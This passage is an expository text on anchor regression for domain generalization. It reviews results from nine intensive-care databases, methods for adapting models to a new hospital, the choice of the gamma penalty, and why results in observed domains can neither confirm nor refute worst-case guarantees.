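Unlike a causal predictor, anchor regression uses all covariates. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied it to data from about 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They expect hidden confounding in such data. Severely ill patients receive drugs that raise blood pressure, so the use of these drugs is correlated with death, and the correlation can change with a hospital's treatment policy.

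Six databases, from the United States and Europe, served for training. To test on one of them, Londschien and colleagues trained on the other five. They designated three more in advance as especially dissimilar:

- 12 hospitals around Chicago, whose records are sparser
- a children's hospital in the Chinese province of Zhejiang
- a hospital in Zigong, China, with data only on patients with suspected infections

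The models predicted blood creatinine 24 hours ahead, blood lactate four hours ahead, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and circulatory failure within eight hours. The anchor was the database a patient came from. Besides the linear method, Londschien and colleagues developed anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to boosted trees but has no comparable worst-case guarantee.

For creatinine, the penalty reduced the mean squared error of boosted trees by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. It reduced the linear model's error by about 1% to 3% in the two Chinese databases and in one from Salzburg. In other databases, the error fell little or not at all. These results use a good value of $\gamma$ for each target, which a user would not know in advance.

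#### Gains expressed as numbers of patients

To judge whether 1% matters, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients a model trained only on the target hospital's data would need to match the anchor model. They trained such models on random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients, 20 times for each size, and took the median performance.

In several databases, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the same model without the penalty. This held for boosted trees in an older Boston database, and for the linear model in Salzburg, in Zigong and in a collection from 207 US hospitals. The children's hospital had the largest gain in squared error, but a local model there needed fewer than 100 patients to match the anchor models. Beyond that number, the external model had no advantage over a local one unless the hospital also adapted it.

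Adaptation means refitting the external model to local data. For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues penalize the distance between the new coefficients and the external ones. For boosted trees, they keep the splits and update only the predicted values. They distinguish three regimes by the number of local patients. With very few, the external model performs best unchanged. With more, the refitted model performs best, and with many, a model trained only on the hospital's own data performs best. The boundaries depend on the task and on how much the hospital differs from the others.

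#### Choosing the penalty and the anchor

Cross-validation that left out one training database at a time usually selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this reasonable for the six core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. Setting $\gamma$ from the expected size of the shift did not work well either, because the best value depended on the ordinary penalty on the size of the coefficients. When they made that penalty ten times as strong, the best $\gamma$ fell about tenfold, and they know of no explanation for this.

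The linear guarantee also covers only a small part of what could change. Six databases can differ in their averages along at most five independent directions, while the models had 100 to 200 covariates. A children's hospital probably differs from adult wards in many other ways. The gains there are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them.

Other anchors also worked, including diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. These codes can be effects of the patient's condition, so they violate the assumption that nothing inside the system influences the anchor. The penalty still improved some predictions, which Londschien and colleagues take as a sign that the method tolerates some violations, but better accuracy does not restore the guarantee.

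### Bicycle rentals

In a smaller field study in the original anchor regression paper, Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from the weather. A $\gamma$ of about 2 performed best in their cross-validation, which used a high quantile of the errors across held-out groups. This value covers shifts about 1.4 times as large as those typical of the training data. Because the held-out groups came from the same data set as the training groups, the study tests protection against less favourable groups of a familiar kind, not against a new kind of shift.

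### Observed domains and the worst case

A handful of observed domains may not include a shift close to the worst one that a guarantee covers. In the example with two kinds of school, least squares has risk $3.22 + 0.44t^2$ when a new school adds $t$ hours, and the structural coefficient has risk 5. If $t$ varies between new schools with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, least squares has an average risk of 3.67, clearly lower than 5. If the shifts are also normally distributed, the structural coefficient does better only at the roughly 5% of schools with shifts beyond two hours. A researcher who tests 16 such schools has a 47% chance of finding that least squares does better at every one. The risk of least squares at a school that adds ten hours would still be about 48.

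Average performance therefore can neither refute nor confirm the worst-case guarantee. A method may do well in every observed domain because none of them contains the shift that would harm it. So the gains in intensive care do not confirm the guarantee, and the losses in Nastl and Hardt's tasks do not refute it.

A single domain can provide evidence against the assumptions. For a numerical outcome with noise of constant variance, the causal function's expected squared error should be the same in every domain. If the measured error in one domain is higher by more than sampling error can explain, some assumption has failed there.

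Using the risk in the worst observed domain instead of the average creates another problem, because that risk includes noise, as Londschien notes. Suppose one hospital has an average error of zero and a variance of 4, while another has a squared average error of 2 and a variance of 1. The first has the higher risk, 4 against 3, but only the second has a systematic error that a more robust predictor might remove. In the intensive-care data, errors differed between hospitals by much more than any method reduced them, so the hospital with the highest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift. One remedy is to subtract the risk of the best predictor for each domain, which requires labelled data from that domain. The comparison with local patients serves a similar purpose.

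A more informative test would use a natural shift that is known to be large and whose source is understood. Nastl and Hardt suggest two candidates. One is a Boston hospital's 2008 change of clinical information system. Models trained on the raw records became much less accurate after the change, but models that used the same measurements grouped into clinical concepts remained surprisingly accurate.

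In records from 78 American hospitals, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records to decide whom to treat at home would endanger these patients. Asthma may well be a true cause of death from pneumonia here, so selecting causal features would not be enough. The model would also need to include the treatment, because the decision changes it.
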